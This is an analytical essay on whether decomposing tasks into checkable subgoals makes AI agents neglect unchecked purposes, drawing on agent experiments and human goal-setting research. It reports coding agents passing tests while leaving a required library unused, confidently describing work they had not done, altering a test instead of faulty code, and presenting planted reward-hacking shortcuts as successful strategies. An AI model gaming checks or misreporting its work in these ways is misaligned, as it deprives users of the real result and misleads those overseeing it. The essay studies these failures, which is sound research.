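# Does breaking goals into checkable subgoals make AI agents optimize too narrowly?

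## Purposes, subgoals and checks

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as a web browser, a file system or a company's email, that repeatedly chooses and takes actions until it judges a task finished. Most tasks worth giving to an agent take more than one action, so agents split them into smaller goals, called *subgoals*. Researchers call this process *decomposition*. A subgoal often comes with a *check*, a procedure for determining whether the agent has met it, such as a unit test (a short program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right answer), an item on a checklist or a score from a second model.

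The *purpose* of a task is whatever the person who set it wants to be true at the end, including conditions they never wrote down. A check is only a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that purpose. Management researchers have long warned, most famously in *Goals Gone Wild* (2009), that specific, measurable goals lead employees to neglect whatever the goals leave out. If AI agents respond to checked subgoals in the same way, then breaking up a goal makes their work manageable and easy to inspect, but also makes it worse where nobody checks. It is hard to find out whether they do, because several different failures produce the same visible result, in which every check passes but the user is unhappy.

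### How an agent splits a task

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, give a worked example. A company asks an agent to review its software subscriptions and recommend which contracts to renew, renegotiate or cancel. Their breakdown has eight subgoals, among them:

- find the budget target, the usage thresholds and the notice periods for cancelling;
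- pull usage data for each tool from its admin dashboard;
- match spending against usage and flag tools that look underused or redundant;
- investigate edge cases, such as a rarely used tool that supports a critical integration;
- write the recommendation.

Most of these subgoals split again. Pulling usage data means finding each dashboard, exporting the activity reports, working around the tools that have no export option, and merging everything into one sheet. Ritchie and colleagues reconstructed one successful run on an office task as a tree of 53 goals, nested up to ten levels deep. The run took 42 tool calls.

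At every point in such a tree, the agent runs the same loop. It compares what it knows about the situation with the current goal, acts, looks at the result, and then either tries again or returns to the goal above. The comparison is the check, which *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) writes as a function Φ(g, s′). The function equals 1 if and only if s′, the state the agent observes after acting, shows the intended effects of subgoal g. A language model judges whether it does. If the subgoal has succeeded, the agent moves on to the next one. If it has failed, the agent retries, resumes the plan from the last successful subgoal, or writes a new plan. The function takes only the subgoal and the resulting state as inputs, not the purpose the subgoal serves, so the agent has no reason to replan when a subgoal succeeds but damages something elsewhere.

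This could happen in the subscription review. Suppose the company is still slightly over budget, and the agent meets the budget subgoal by cancelling a cheap tool that hardly anyone opens. But a tool the company is keeping depended on an integration with the cancelled one, and that integration silently breaks.

Ritchie and colleagues invented this case to illustrate a type of failure. It also counts less against decomposition than it first appears to. Their own list has a step about edge cases that would catch the problem if whoever wrote the list thought of integrations and the agent connected what it learned in that step to the decision to cancel. An agent that did the review without a list could easily have cancelled the same tool.

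### Contract-first decomposition

A serious safety argument supports making every subgoal checkable. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "contract-first decomposition", a rule that an agent may delegate a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system keeps splitting the task until each piece matches an available method of verification, such as an automated test or a formal proof. How a task is divided therefore depends on which checks are available.

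Tomašev and two colleagues at Google DeepMind describe large markets in which agents hire other agents, often strangers, in chains too long for any person to follow. A delegator that can verify a result does not have to trust whoever produced it. Work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, needs either a highly trusted agent or a lot of expensive human oversight. The researchers also worry that when a subtask fails inside an opaque system, nobody can tell incompetence from malice, so they want an auditable record for each piece of work. They also use verification to assign liability. If A hires B and B hires C, then B must verify C's work and answer to A for it, with a signed record passing up the chain.

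These are good reasons concerning trust and blame, but they do not establish that the verified pieces add up to what the user wanted. Tomašev and colleagues concede part of this, writing that people can disagree about subjective work even with a precise rubric, and that errors may surface long after everyone has marked the task complete. In discussing misuse, they add that a harmful plan may become visible only once someone puts the results together, since each part can look benign. The cancelled subscription has the same structure, except that nobody intended harm.

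Recursively splitting a task makes it verifiable only if checking the pieces also checks the quality that matters. One could split "design a compelling logo" into file format, number of colours and legibility at small sizes, and verify each of these without learning whether the logo is compelling. Tomašev and colleagues seem to accept this, because they use the logo as their example of a task that typically needs a human to supply the values and give repeated feedback.

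Versions of the rule already appear elsewhere. *DelegateEval* (2026), a benchmark for personal service agents, concludes from it that whoever splits a task must work out in advance how to show that the work is complete. *MS-Eval* (2026), which tests how agents delegate to subagents (agents that each receive one part of the work), includes a prompt that permits delegation only where the subtask can yield "an independently verifiable deliverable". In a March 2026 post on building whole applications without human help, an engineer at Anthropic describes "sprint contracts", in which the agent that will write a feature and the agent that will grade it negotiate what "done" means before any coding begins. The contract for one sprint, which covered the level editor of a program for making video games, had 27 criteria.

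### What narrow optimization is

An agent optimizes narrowly when it does well on the checked subgoals but neglects parts of the purpose that it could have served. An experiment in *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) shows why the agent's ability to serve those parts is the most important condition in this definition.

Ma and colleagues asked two commercial coding agents to rebuild a data table, a standard web page component, in a different programming framework. The instructions always required a reusable library, meaning code that other programmers can import into their own projects. A suite of 222 tests checked whether the table worked correctly by operating a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests and wrote real libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. In twelve other runs, the agents could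 run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. Eleven of those runs passed 221 or 222 tests. But in seven of the twelve, the agent built at least one of four audited functions (selecting, sorting, resizing, keyboard navigation) directly into the demo page, and either left the library's version unused or never wrote one. When the researchers disabled the unused library code, the tests still passed.

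The runs without tests show that these agents could build a working library, and they had been instructed to build one. But they neglected the part of the request that no test checked. This pattern fits the definition, but it is not yet evidence about decomposition, because the tests applied to the whole task rather than to one subgoal.

The Anthropic engineer also had a team of agents build a music-production program. The model cannot hear, so the grading agent was of limited help with musical taste. The resulting songs were dull because of this lack of ability rather than neglect.

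Deliberate cheating is a separate problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and records whether agents take them. Automated judges labelled 681 runs as *reward hacking* (scoring well on a proxy without achieving what it stands for). In 291 of these, the agent identified the shortcut in its write-up and presented it as a successful strategy. An agent can also optimize narrowly without this awareness. Ferreira (2026) points out in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* that an agent with no self-interest can still damage the user's broader purpose by succeeding at a local task, if the proxy for the goal is incomplete.

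An agent can also lose information between steps. Ritchie and colleagues imagine that the agent reviewing subscriptions notices that most of one tool's activity comes from service accounts, which are logins used by other programs. It then includes only the human logins in its comparison, so a heavily used tool looks unused. If the agent recommends cancelling the tool, it is serving the purpose as well as it can with the facts it kept.

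Real cases aren't always this easy to classify. In one software task that Ritchie and colleagues analysed, a model made a plain mistake by calling a function by a name that the file had never defined, and 19 tests failed. But when the model's own test exposed the problem, it changed the test's set-up instead of the faulty code, which is harder to classify. Ma and colleagues are also unsure whether their agents knew they were aiming at the tests. Some of the working notes suggest that they did, but the agents described a complete library so confidently in their closing messages that they may not have noticed it was missing.

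Papers disagree on whether narrow optimization counts as reward hacking. Ma and colleagues do not call their result reward hacking, because the tests were sound and a correct library would have passed all of them. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, counts both under-investment in unmeasured quality and tampering with the test environment as reward hacking, but argues against combining the two in one rate. A reported rate of reward hacking may therefore include a lot of narrow optimization or none.

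### The argument and the comparison it needs

The case that checkable subgoals make agents too narrow has three steps:

1. The checks cover less than the purpose.
2. The agent works towards the checks.
3. Therefore the part that the checks leave out fares worse than it would have if the same agent had been given the goal whole.

The first premise is nearly always true, since a purpose includes unwritten conditions and nobody can test for all of them. The size of the gap between the purpose and the tests varies. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 programming tasks, uses one suite of tests to check a program's features singly and a second, held-out suite to check them in combination. For example, one database query may have to join two tables, group the rows and filter the groups. The written specification requires every combination, but the first suite tests none of them.

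The second premise is less secure. One agent in the library experiment planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe" (the harness is the test software). But in another run, the same agent had the tests available, never ran them, and delivered an intact library that passed 161 of the 222 tests. When the other agent's prompt described the tests as an aid and not the goal, it passed all 222 in all three runs, with its library fully in use. It still left out things it had done unprompted when it had no tests to run, such as writing its own tests and the file needed to publish the library. Agents evidently work towards checks to different degrees, and the wording of a prompt may affect how much they do so.

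The third step claims that *U*(split) < *U*(whole), where *U* is how well the agent serves the part of the purpose that the checks miss when it is given the task split into subgoals or whole. A split task that is finished badly cannot establish this alone, because *U*(whole) may be equally low if the agent is careless about that part however it is given the task. The claim also does not cover the part of the purpose that is checked, which may improve enough to make splitting worthwhile.

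Anthropic's game-making program had the same confusing workflow whether or not it was built in sprints. Nothing told the user to create characters and objects before trying to fill a level with them. It would be natural to blame the sprint version's 27-item contracts, which focused on individual features, but the flaw also appeared when the engineer gave the same model the same one-sentence request with no sprints and no grader. That version also had a much worse flaw, since the game did not respond to the controls, while the game in the sprint version was playable.

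The two runs in this comparison differed in budget, instructions, how the work was divided and how it was checked, so the result doesn't show which of these mattered. The elaborate run cost more than twenty times as much as the other, and it began with a planning agent expanding the request into a specification with 16 features.

Four differences between runs bear directly on the argument. The first is *dividing*, or whether anyone splits the goal. Anthropic's engineer later removed the sprints but kept the grader, which made a single pass at the end, so work can be checked without being divided. (A newer model arrived at the same time and the test task changed, so this doesn't show what the sprints had contributed.) The second is *checking*, or whether anyone tests the result. The third is *showing the checks*, or whether the agent can see or run them while it works. Ma and colleagues checked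 all 18 of their runs but varied whether the checks were shown, so their experiment is evidence about visible tests, not subgoals. The fourth is *rewarding*, in which a developer trains the model to make behaviour that passes checks more likely. Ritchie and colleagues did this with partial credit for each criterion met on office tasks, and the model also improved at software tasks. Rewarding can shape what an agent does later, even on jobs where it sees no check.

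Contract-first decomposition combines most of these. It divides the task to suit the checks, writes the checks into a contract before work starts, and makes the agent's payment and reputation depend on passing, which resembles a reward even if no training follows. If agents working under such contracts neglected the user's purpose, the division into subgoals would be only one possible cause.

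## What research on human goal setting found

Psychologists and management researchers have run hundreds of experiments on the effects of giving people a target. Typically, they tell one group to "do your best" and give another a specific number to reach, usually a hard one. Hardly any of these experiments split a task into parts, so they can't show what splitting does. They test the second premise of the argument, that whoever gets a target works towards it. A few also measured how well the "do your best" group did on work that the other group's target didn't cover, which is close to the comparison needed for the third step.

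### The benefit that both sides accept

The psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham built most of goal-setting theory, whose central claim is that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than with an easy one or an instruction to do their best. The evidence for this is very good. Locke and Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies in 1990, and the benefit appears in tasks as different as solving anagrams and welding. Wright's *Goal Setting and Monetary Incentives* cites a review that found a median performance gain of 11%. Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues accept the result even in *Goals Gone Wild*, the best-known attack on the theory.

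The claim holds only if the person is committed to the goal, can reach it and has no other goal that conflicts with it. A performance target can also interfere with learning a complex task, as it did in a simulation of air traffic control described in Locke and Latham's 2002 survey of the field. For such tasks, Locke and Latham recommend a learning goal, such as finding several good ways to do the task, rather than a target for results.

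Some evidence doesn't fit the common explanation that these failures happen because people with a hard target stop experimenting. Earley, Connolly and Ekegren (1989), in *Goals, Strategy Development, and Task Performance*, asked people to make predictions in a simulated stock market. In their third study, of 30 participants, a specific and difficult accuracy goal led people to try more strategies but predict less accurately.

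According to Locke and Latham, a goal makes people try harder, keep going longer, look for ways to succeed and direct their attention to what the goal requires. Directing attention includes "ignoring nongoal-relevant activities", in a passage Wright quotes from their 1990 book. So defenders of goal setting describe the same neglect that critics complain about, and see it as part of why goals work. The two sides disagree about how often the ignored activities matter.

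### What people neglect

Ordóñez and colleagues think the side effects of goal setting matter a lot. They argue that goals narrow people's focus, encourage cheating and excessive risk, hinder learning and cooperation, and make people less interested in the work for its own sake. They compare goal setting to a prescription drug that managers have treated as an over-the-counter remedy.

Their best evidence on narrow focus is an experiment by Staw and Boettger (1990). Students proofread a paragraph, supposedly for a brochure promoting their business college, that contained both grammatical errors and blatant errors of content. Some students were told to correct the grammar, some to correct the content, and others just to do their best. Those told to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds of error. Wright describes two experiments with a promotional brochure in which some people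 had a goal of correcting a specific number of errors. They too were less likely to remove or rewrite inappropriate content.

This is about as close as the human research comes to comparing *U*(split) with *U*(whole), but the result fits two explanations. Staw and Boettger write that goals "inform the individual about what behavior is valued and appropriate", so a student whose instructions mention only grammar may reasonably conclude that someone else is responsible for the content. Or the student may be too absorbed in commas to notice that a paragraph is absurd. A sentence about what the brochure is for might fix the first problem but do nothing about the second.

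Ordóñez and colleagues favour the second one. They cite a video by Simons and Chabris (1999). Many viewers who are counting basketball passes don't notice someone in a gorilla suit walk through the game. This result is good evidence that a target can use up attention, but weaker evidence of harm, because nobody had asked the viewers to watch for anything else.

Numerical targets often leave out quality. In four experiments by Bavelas and Lee (1978), on tasks such as adding numbers and estimating sums, people given harder quantity goals did more work, but of lower quality. Those experiments set no quality goals, but adding one does not always prevent the problem. Gilliland and Landis (1992) gave people both kinds of goal in a stock-selection task, and when both were difficult, participants sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. Ordóñez and colleagues suggest that people favour goals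 that are easier to achieve and measure.

Other experiments had better results. Terborg and Miller (1978) had people assemble toy models, with a target of nine models and a quality target of 10 points out of 12. The goals affected both quantity and quality, whereas paying by the piece affected only quantity. Furst (1989), in *Influence of Feedback Specificity and Simultaneous Goals on Task Performance*, set both kinds of goal on another assembly task and varied how specific the feedback was. Specific feedback about quality improved quality, and Furst did not find the trade-off that one theory predicted, in which specific feedback about one goal draws effort away from the other.

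The difficulty of the targets may explain why these results differ. People who don't have time to meet both the quantity and quality targets have to fall short on at least one, and they may sacrifice quality because a shortfall there is harder to see. The manufacturer Lincoln Electric avoids this trade-off by paying workers per unit, but only for units that meet its quality standard.

Goals also leave out helping other people. Wright describes an experiment in which participants checked order forms until an actor posing as a co-worker came in and asked how to do the task. People who were strongly committed to their goal and earned a bonus for reaching it tended not to help. Equally committed people on a flat rate helped fairly often, so in this experiment it was the combination of goal and reward that made people less helpful.

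### False reports of success

*Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether goals also make people lie about their results. In each of seven rounds, 154 students had one minute to make words from seven letters. One group was asked only to do its best. Another had a goal of nine words per round, which was the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study. A third group had the same goal and could keep $2 for each round they reached it.

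The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and ticked a box for each round to say whether they had made at least nine valid words. They put their unnamed workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. But an extra round had given each student a unique set of letters, so the researchers could match each workbook to its answer sheet.

| | Do your best | Goal only | Goal and money |
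|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 57 | 44 | 53 |
| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Students who overstated their result at least once | 10.5% | 22.7% | 30.2% |
| False claims in rounds with exactly eight valid words | 4 of 27 | 10 of 29 | 16 of 33 |

The small differences in performance were not statistically significant, so the goals led to dishonesty without a clear benefit. Schweitzer and colleagues think performance didn't clearly improve partly because one minute leaves little time to persist, and persistence is one of the main ways goals help.

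Most students never made a false claim, and those who did mostly lied about near misses. Students with goals who admitted some failures and hid others averaged 5.00 words in the rounds where they admitted failing and 7.46 in the rounds where they hid it. Carelessness doesn't explain the false claims well, because students with goals overstated their results more often than they understated them, while the "do your best" group erred about equally in both directions. Only one of the paid students took money for a round without claiming to have earned it, and the amount was one dollar.

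Schweitzer and colleagues conclude that a goal encourages lying even when no money depends on it, but the evidence for this is thin. Ten of the 44 students with an unpaid goal overstated at least once, compared with six of the 57 with no goal. That difference is significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.048), which looks only for an effect in the predicted direction, but it would miss the usual 0.05 threshold on a two-sided test. The evidence is much stronger when the two goal groups are combined.

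Later work supports the link between goals and cheating for at least some goals. *Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) reports laboratory and field studies in which learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance. Outcome goals had a harmful effect that grew as the goals became more difficult.

It is less clear why goals have this effect. Barsky (2008), in *Understanding the Ethical Cost of Organizational Goal-Setting*, proposes that goals make ethical problems harder to notice and misconduct easier to excuse. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* attributes the effect to fatigue, because one hard goal after another wears down self-control. Part of *Motivated to disengage* criticizes earlier researchers for assuming that people cheat just to get the reward.

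### The dispute over *Goals Gone Wild*

*Goals Gone Wild* is famous largely for its stories about companies. In the early 1990s, the retailer Sears gave its car repair staff a sales quota of $147 an hour. Wright reports that California state investigators then posed as customers and paid for unnecessary repairs on 34 of 38 visits, at an average of $235. Sears's chairman admitted that the way the company set goals had contributed to the problem.

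The other well-known story is about the Ford Pinto, which Ford wanted to weigh under 2,000 pounds, cost under $2,000 and be on sale in 1970. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, managers rushing to meet these goals signed off on safety checks that nobody had carried out, and the finished car could catch fire in a collision.

Neither case includes a comparison with what would have happened without the specific goals. Sears introduced commissions along with its quotas, so the commissions may have done as much damage as the quotas. Nobody knows how safe the Pinto would have been if Ford had just asked its engineers for a good small car.

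In a fierce reply in 2009, Locke and Latham accused the critics of "treating anecdotes as evidence" and of ignoring research. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009), the critics answered that they had also cited experiments, including some on proofreading and word-making, and that anecdotes are a good way to find questions worth testing. They then added an anecdote about General Motors, which in 2002 had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a goal of 29%. Executives wore pins bearing the number 29, and the company expanded its interest-free loans while losing money on each vehicle.

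Locke and Latham wrote of the word-making experiment, "fair enough, but is this a typical finding?" The critics agreed that it was not, but argued that researchers rarely find cheating because they rarely run experiments in which anyone could cheat.

Locke and Latham also objected that *Goals Gone Wild* contained no new studies, and the critics replied that the journal exists to explain existing research to non-experts. Locke and Latham claimed that they had been among the first to warn of the dangers. The critics answered that those warnings had treated the problems as minor and offered mostly untested remedies. One remedy for dishonesty, for example, was that firms should have control systems and fire offenders however much revenue they bring in.

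In a smaller dispute, Locke and Latham attributed to the critics the view that "goals should be used only in the narrowest of circumstances". Ordóñez and colleagues replied that other researchers had made this claim, and that they had only called their own cautious approach consistent with it. This objection is a bit weak, since they had cited the claim with approval. Latham and Locke (2009) responded again in *Science and Ethics*, a paper in the same issue of the journal.

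The exchange about typical findings matters most for AI agents. If an experimenter sets a goal for solving anagrams and then counts only the anagrams solved, the experiment can't show whether people neglected anything outside the goal. Hundreds of such experiments establish that performance improves on the part that someone checks, but they didn't measure *U*. The critics can't infer from these missing measurements that neglect is common, either. It remains unclear how often goals do serious harm at work.

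In at least one case, a narrow target served a wider purpose. *Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2017) reports two field experiments with almost 4,000 students in total. In one, students set a goal for how many online practice exams to take. They were 5% more likely than a control group to get at least a B+ in the course, according to Government Executive's *Setting Goals Around Tasks, Not Outcomes, is the Best Way to Improve* (2017). In the other, students who set a goal for their grade did no better than those without one. The researchers did not test the two kinds of goal against each other. Still, pursuing a set number of practice exams seems to have helped students learn the material, probably in part because it is hard to practise for an exam without learning something.

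Later evidence casts doubt on one supposed side effect of goals, that people treat them as ceilings and stop working once they reach them. Ordóñez and colleagues, who make this claim, cite a 1997 study of New York taxi drivers, who seemed to go home early on rainy days because they reached their daily earnings target sooner. *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2015) used records of taxi trips in the city from 2009 to 2013 and found that drivers tended to work more when they could earn more.

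### Mistaking the measure for the purpose

The students who corrected only grammar presumably still knew that a brochure should make sense. Accounting researchers study a different failure, *surrogation*, in which a manager loses sight of what a measure stands for and treats the measure as the thing itself. Suppose a company wants loyal customers and tracks loyalty with a satisfaction survey. A manager who games the survey knows that a higher score isn't the same as loyalty, while one who surrogates sincerely believes that raising the score has made customers more loyal.

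Choi, Hecht and Tayler ran experiments on surrogation, in which managers treat a measure of a company's strategy as if it were the strategy itself. In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they found that people surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures of the same strategic aim than when it depended on one. In a 2013 paper, they found that people who had helped choose the strategy surrogated less than people who had not.

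Both results suggest that people hold on to a purpose better when something keeps it separate from any single number. So adding checks can sometimes reduce narrowness, if the checks measure different aspects of the purpose. The tests in the library experiment did not, because they all ran through the same demo page.

### Which side effects need a human being

Some of these effects depend on feelings or fatigue. Missing a hard goal can make people doubt their abilities, and working for targets can spoil their enjoyment of a task. If people cheat because their self-control is worn down, there is no particular reason to expect the same fatigue in a language model. An agent might behave similarly for other reasons, but these human experiments would not be evidence that it does.

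The explanation for false reports applies only partly to AI agents. Schweitzer and colleagues attribute the students' false reports to two feelings, the satisfaction of claiming success and the discomfort of admitting a near miss. But the boxes the students ticked were also the only thing that determined whether they had officially succeeded. If a developer trains an agent with a reward that depends on the agent's own report, false reports can increase that reward without any pride or embarrassment.

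Wright describes experiments in which people set their own targets, and those offered a bonus for reaching their targets chose lower ones. This requires only that the same party sets the target and gains from meeting it. An AI agent that helps negotiate its own contract could be in that position if its reward depended on passing.

Ordóñez and colleagues report that people with specific, challenging goals choose riskier gambles, and that negotiators with goals more often fail to reach a deal. One theory attributes this to people's dislike of falling short of a reference point. But any agent that cares only about reaching a threshold will sometimes prefer a bad gamble, even without that dislike. Suppose that in the word game one method gives eight words every round, while another gives ten words in 40% of rounds and three in the rest. The second method averages only 5.8 words, but if the goal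 is nine, it succeeds 40% of the time and the first method never does.

Narrow focus doesn't require feelings either. Anyone who spends limited time on a stated target has less left for everything else, and the same shortage causes the trade-off between quantity and quality. The other explanation of the proofreading result, that people read a goal as a statement of what matters, applies to AI agents at least as easily. A language model gets most of its information about what its user wants from the instructions it receives. If those instructions mention only grammar, the agent has the same reason as the student to leave the content alone, and it may have even less information about what the brochure is for.

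## Experiments on subgoals in people

The students who neglected a brochure's content each had a single goal that wasn't derived from a larger one. To test the effect of dividing a goal, researchers have to give some people a large goal whole and others the same goal split into subgoals. A smaller group of experiments makes this comparison, and most of the results favour dividing.

In most of these experiments the goal is a quantity, such as pages, dollars or hours, and the subgoals add up to the whole. *Small victories*, a paper on splitting up large tasks, describes this kind of division, in which completing all the subtasks is equivalent to completing the task. Seijts and Latham (2005), in *Learning vs performance goals*, give the example of the swimmer John Naber, who wanted an Olympic gold medal and set himself subgoals of getting a few hundredths of a second faster, which add up to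 a faster race. But an agent's checked subgoals usually leave out part of the goal, which is the first premise of the argument against them. So experiments on quantities mostly show whether dividing a goal makes people do more, and only a few measured anything else.

### Children learning subtraction

Bandura and Schunk (1981) measured a lot more in *Cultivating Competence, Self-Efficacy, and Intrinsic Interest Through Proximal Self-Motivation*. They studied 40 children, aged seven to ten, who were very bad at subtraction and had little interest in it. A third couldn't solve any of the 25 problems on a first test. Bandura and Schunk wrote seven lessons, each on one operation such as borrowing from zero, with 42 pages of problems in all. The children worked through them alone, in half-hour sessions on consecutive school days.

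An experimenter suggested that one group aim for six pages per session and that a second group aim to finish all 42 pages by the end of the seventh session, which is the same pace. The experimenter told a third group to do as many pages as they could, and a fourth group got no lessons. Bandura and Schunk tested everyone after four sessions.

| | Six pages a session | 42 pages in total | As many as possible |
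|---|---|---|---|
| Material finished after four sessions | 74% | 55% | 53% |
| Average time per lesson | 21 minutes | 29 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Accuracy in judging which problems they could solve | 80% | 54% | 51% |

The children with subgoals did clearly better on the subtraction test than any other group. Each group had only ten children, though, and while the subgoal group worked faster and finished more material than the 42-page group, neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Some of the advantage on the test probably came from finishing more lessons, since the test covered all seven operations.

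Children with a target of six pages a session could have met it by rushing, without understanding the material. But 17 of the 25 test problems were harder than anything in the lessons, and the children improved about as much on those as on the familiar kinds. They also exceeded the target. Six pages a session would have taken them through 57% of the material in four sessions, and they finished 74%.

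Bandura and Schunk also checked whether the subgoals had reduced the children's interest or drawn effort away from other work. In a later session, they gave each child subtraction problems and puzzles that involved matching symbols to digits, and let the child choose what to work on. In the subgoal group, 90% did some subtraction, compared with about 40% of the other children. The subgoal group also did as much work on the puzzles as the others.

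In this experiment, the parts of the purpose without a target improved along with the part that had one. However, the experiment compared children who had subgoals with children who couldn't make their own. Bandura and Schunk note that people with a distant goal tend to split it into daily ones, but these children hadn't yet learned to divide, so they couldn't work out how many of the 42 pages to do in each of the seven sessions. An AI agent given a whole goal will normally split it without help, so it may gain much less from having someone else do the splitting.

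### Adding subgoals to an overall goal

In *The effects of proximal and distal goals on performance*, Latham and Seijts (1999) paid 39 young adults by the piece to make toys in a business simulation. They urged one group to do its best, gave another an overall earnings goal, and gave a third an overall goal plus a goal for each round. The information players needed changed between rounds. According to *A Field Experiment on Subgoal Framing to Boost Volunteering* (Rai, Sharif and colleagues, 2022), people with both kinds of goal outperformed those with only the overall goal. They also became more confident that they could succeed, and greater confidence was associated with better performance.

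There may also be a less psychological reason for this. *The effects of proximal and distal goals on strategy development* reports an experiment in which teams with both near and distant goals outperformed teams with only distant goals. The teams with both set themselves harder goals and put more time and energy into working out how to do the task, and these differences statistically accounted for much of their advantage. Some researchers also think that people discover their errors sooner when they have subgoals. That would be especially useful in a simulation with changing conditions, where a method that worked in round two may lose money in round four.

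Rai and colleagues ran a far larger experiment with Crisis Text Line, a charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message. Every volunteer commits to 200 hours within a year, but fewer than 5% of those who had been there at least a year had done it. The researchers randomly divided 9,108 volunteers into three groups and emailed them every two weeks for 12 weeks. They recommended volunteering four hours every week to one group, eight hours every two weeks to another, and "some hours every week" to the third.

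Both subgoals increased volunteering by about 8%. The large number of participants makes this result fairly secure, but the effect is tiny in absolute terms. Volunteers without a subgoal averaged 45 minutes a week, and the subgoals added about four minutes. The average person with a target of four hours a week was therefore volunteering for less than one hour. The weekly and fortnightly targets worked about equally well while the emails continued, but the effect of the fortnightly target lasted better. Rai and colleagues attribute this to its flexibility, since volunteers who have a bad week can make up the hours in the next.

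In an online work experiment by Koch, people with daily goals set themselves more work in total, and did more, than people with weekly goals. But requiring participants to do a little work each day, which took less than a minute and was meant to get them started, made performance worse because so many dropped out.

These experiments support dividing goals as a way to get more of whatever the subgoals measure, but they are limited evidence about narrow optimization. Latham and Seijts measured money and Rai and colleagues measured minutes, the same quantities used in the targets. A volunteer anxious to complete four hours might have paid less attention to the people texting, and that wouldn't show up in a count of minutes.

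### When one success takes the place of another

Other researchers suspect that reaching a subgoal makes people relax. Fishbach and Dhar (2005), in *Goals as Excuses or Guides*, report four studies in which people who felt they had made progress towards a goal became freer to pursue things that conflicted with it. For example, a dieter pleased with this week's weight loss may feel entitled to some cake.

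*Subgoals as Substitutes or Complements* (Fishbach, Dhar and Zhang, 2006) applies this idea to several subgoals that serve one larger goal. When people thought about their success at the first subgoal, they tended to see further steps as substitutes for what they had already done, and were less inclined to take them. When they thought instead about their commitment to the larger goal, the same success made further steps more attractive. For example, someone who has just been to the gym could think "I've exercised, so lunch doesn't matter" or "I'm getting fit, so I'll have the salad".

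This is the closest the human research comes to showing that subgoals make people neglect the larger goal. However, people could readily recognize the neglected step as part of that goal. The worry about AI agents is mostly about conditions that were never listed, and someone can neglect those without feeling that they have done enough.

The evidence that progress markers cause complacency is mixed. Rai and colleagues cite *Resting on Laurels*, a 2008 paper by Amir and Ariely, both as a study in which subgoals helped and as one in which they backfired. The volunteers that Rai and colleagues studied did more with subgoals, so any complacency was too weak to cancel the benefit. Rai and colleagues also mention a theory that people concentrate on subgoals in the short run but return to the overall goal over time. If so, a brief laboratory task would exaggerate the problem.

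*Focus on Small Steps First, Then Shift to the Larger Goal* (Lee, 2017) describes research by Szu-chi Huang of Stanford. Her research suggests that small achievements motivate people well at the start but less as the end approaches, when people do better to concentrate on the larger goal.

UCLA Anderson Review describes six experiments by Franklin Shaddy and Fishbach in which people put less time and money into something when they saw it as a step towards another goal, even if the step was necessary. A runner who thinks of a diet only as a way to a faster 5K may take the diet less seriously than someone who just wants to eat well. So reminding people of the purpose might encourage them to take the remaining steps but also make them value each step less.

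### Cheating after a series of hard goals

*Goals Gone Wild* warned that hard goals encourage dishonesty. Lisa Ordóñez, who co-wrote it, later tested with David Welsh whether a series of hard goals makes this worse. Their paper, *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals*, compared people told to do their best with people whose goals stayed high, stayed low, rose or fell over several rounds. Quartz's *Setting too many stretch goals can backfire on managers* gives the main results, from 159 undergraduates working for money. More people cheated when they had high goals, and the effect grew with the number of high goals in a row. Starting with a high goal also led to more cheating, even when the later goals were easier.

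These rounds were separate targets rather than parts of a larger task, so the experiment doesn't compare a divided goal with a whole one. It is relevant because people doing a finely divided task also face one pass-or-fail target after another. If subgoals had the same effect, cutting a task into more pieces would create more temptations to cheat, and people would be less able to resist the later ones.

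Later research has cast doubt on Welsh and Ordóñez's explanation that hard goals wear down self-control. A 2016 replication led by Martin Hagger across 23 laboratories found that using self-control did almost nothing to weaken it. Participants might still cheat more after several hard goals for another reason, such as having fallen behind or having got away with cheating once.

### Whether the larger goal has to stay in view

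Much of this evidence is consistent with the idea that subgoals help people who keep the larger goal in mind and harm people who lose sight of it. The successful players in the toy simulation had an overall goal as well as subgoals, and so did the successful teams. Every email to the crisis volunteers presented the weekly hours as a way of meeting the 200-hour commitment. *How Focusing on Superordinate Goals Motivates Broad, Long-Term Goal Pursuit* (2018), a review, argues on theoretical grounds that attention to the larger goal sustains long-term effort.

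But none of those three experiments included a group with subgoals and no overall goal, so they can't show that the overall goal contributed anything. Bandura and Schunk's children were close to that condition, and they did very well. The experimenter suggested they do six pages a session and never mentioned finishing all 42 as a goal, although the whole stack lay on the table and the children knew there would be seven sessions. The direct evidence for the pattern comes mainly from Fishbach, Dhar and Zhang, who varied what people were thinking about.

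The subtraction lessons may have been an exception because completing all the subgoals also completed the larger goal. A child who forgot about the 42 pages but did six a day would still finish on time. When subgoals leave out part of the purpose, someone has to remember what's missing, so keeping the larger goal in mind should matter much more. That would explain both results, but these experiments don't test it.

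### What would have to be true of an AI agent

Most of the benefits in these experiments came from overcoming human weaknesses. Rai and colleagues expected subgoals to work by making people more confident, less likely to procrastinate and more willing to commit. An agent that starts work as soon as it gets a prompt doesn't procrastinate, so an 8% gain among volunteers is little reason to expect a gain in agents. Early feedback is more likely to help agents, because it could stop one from persisting with a bad method, provided it changes method when a check fails.

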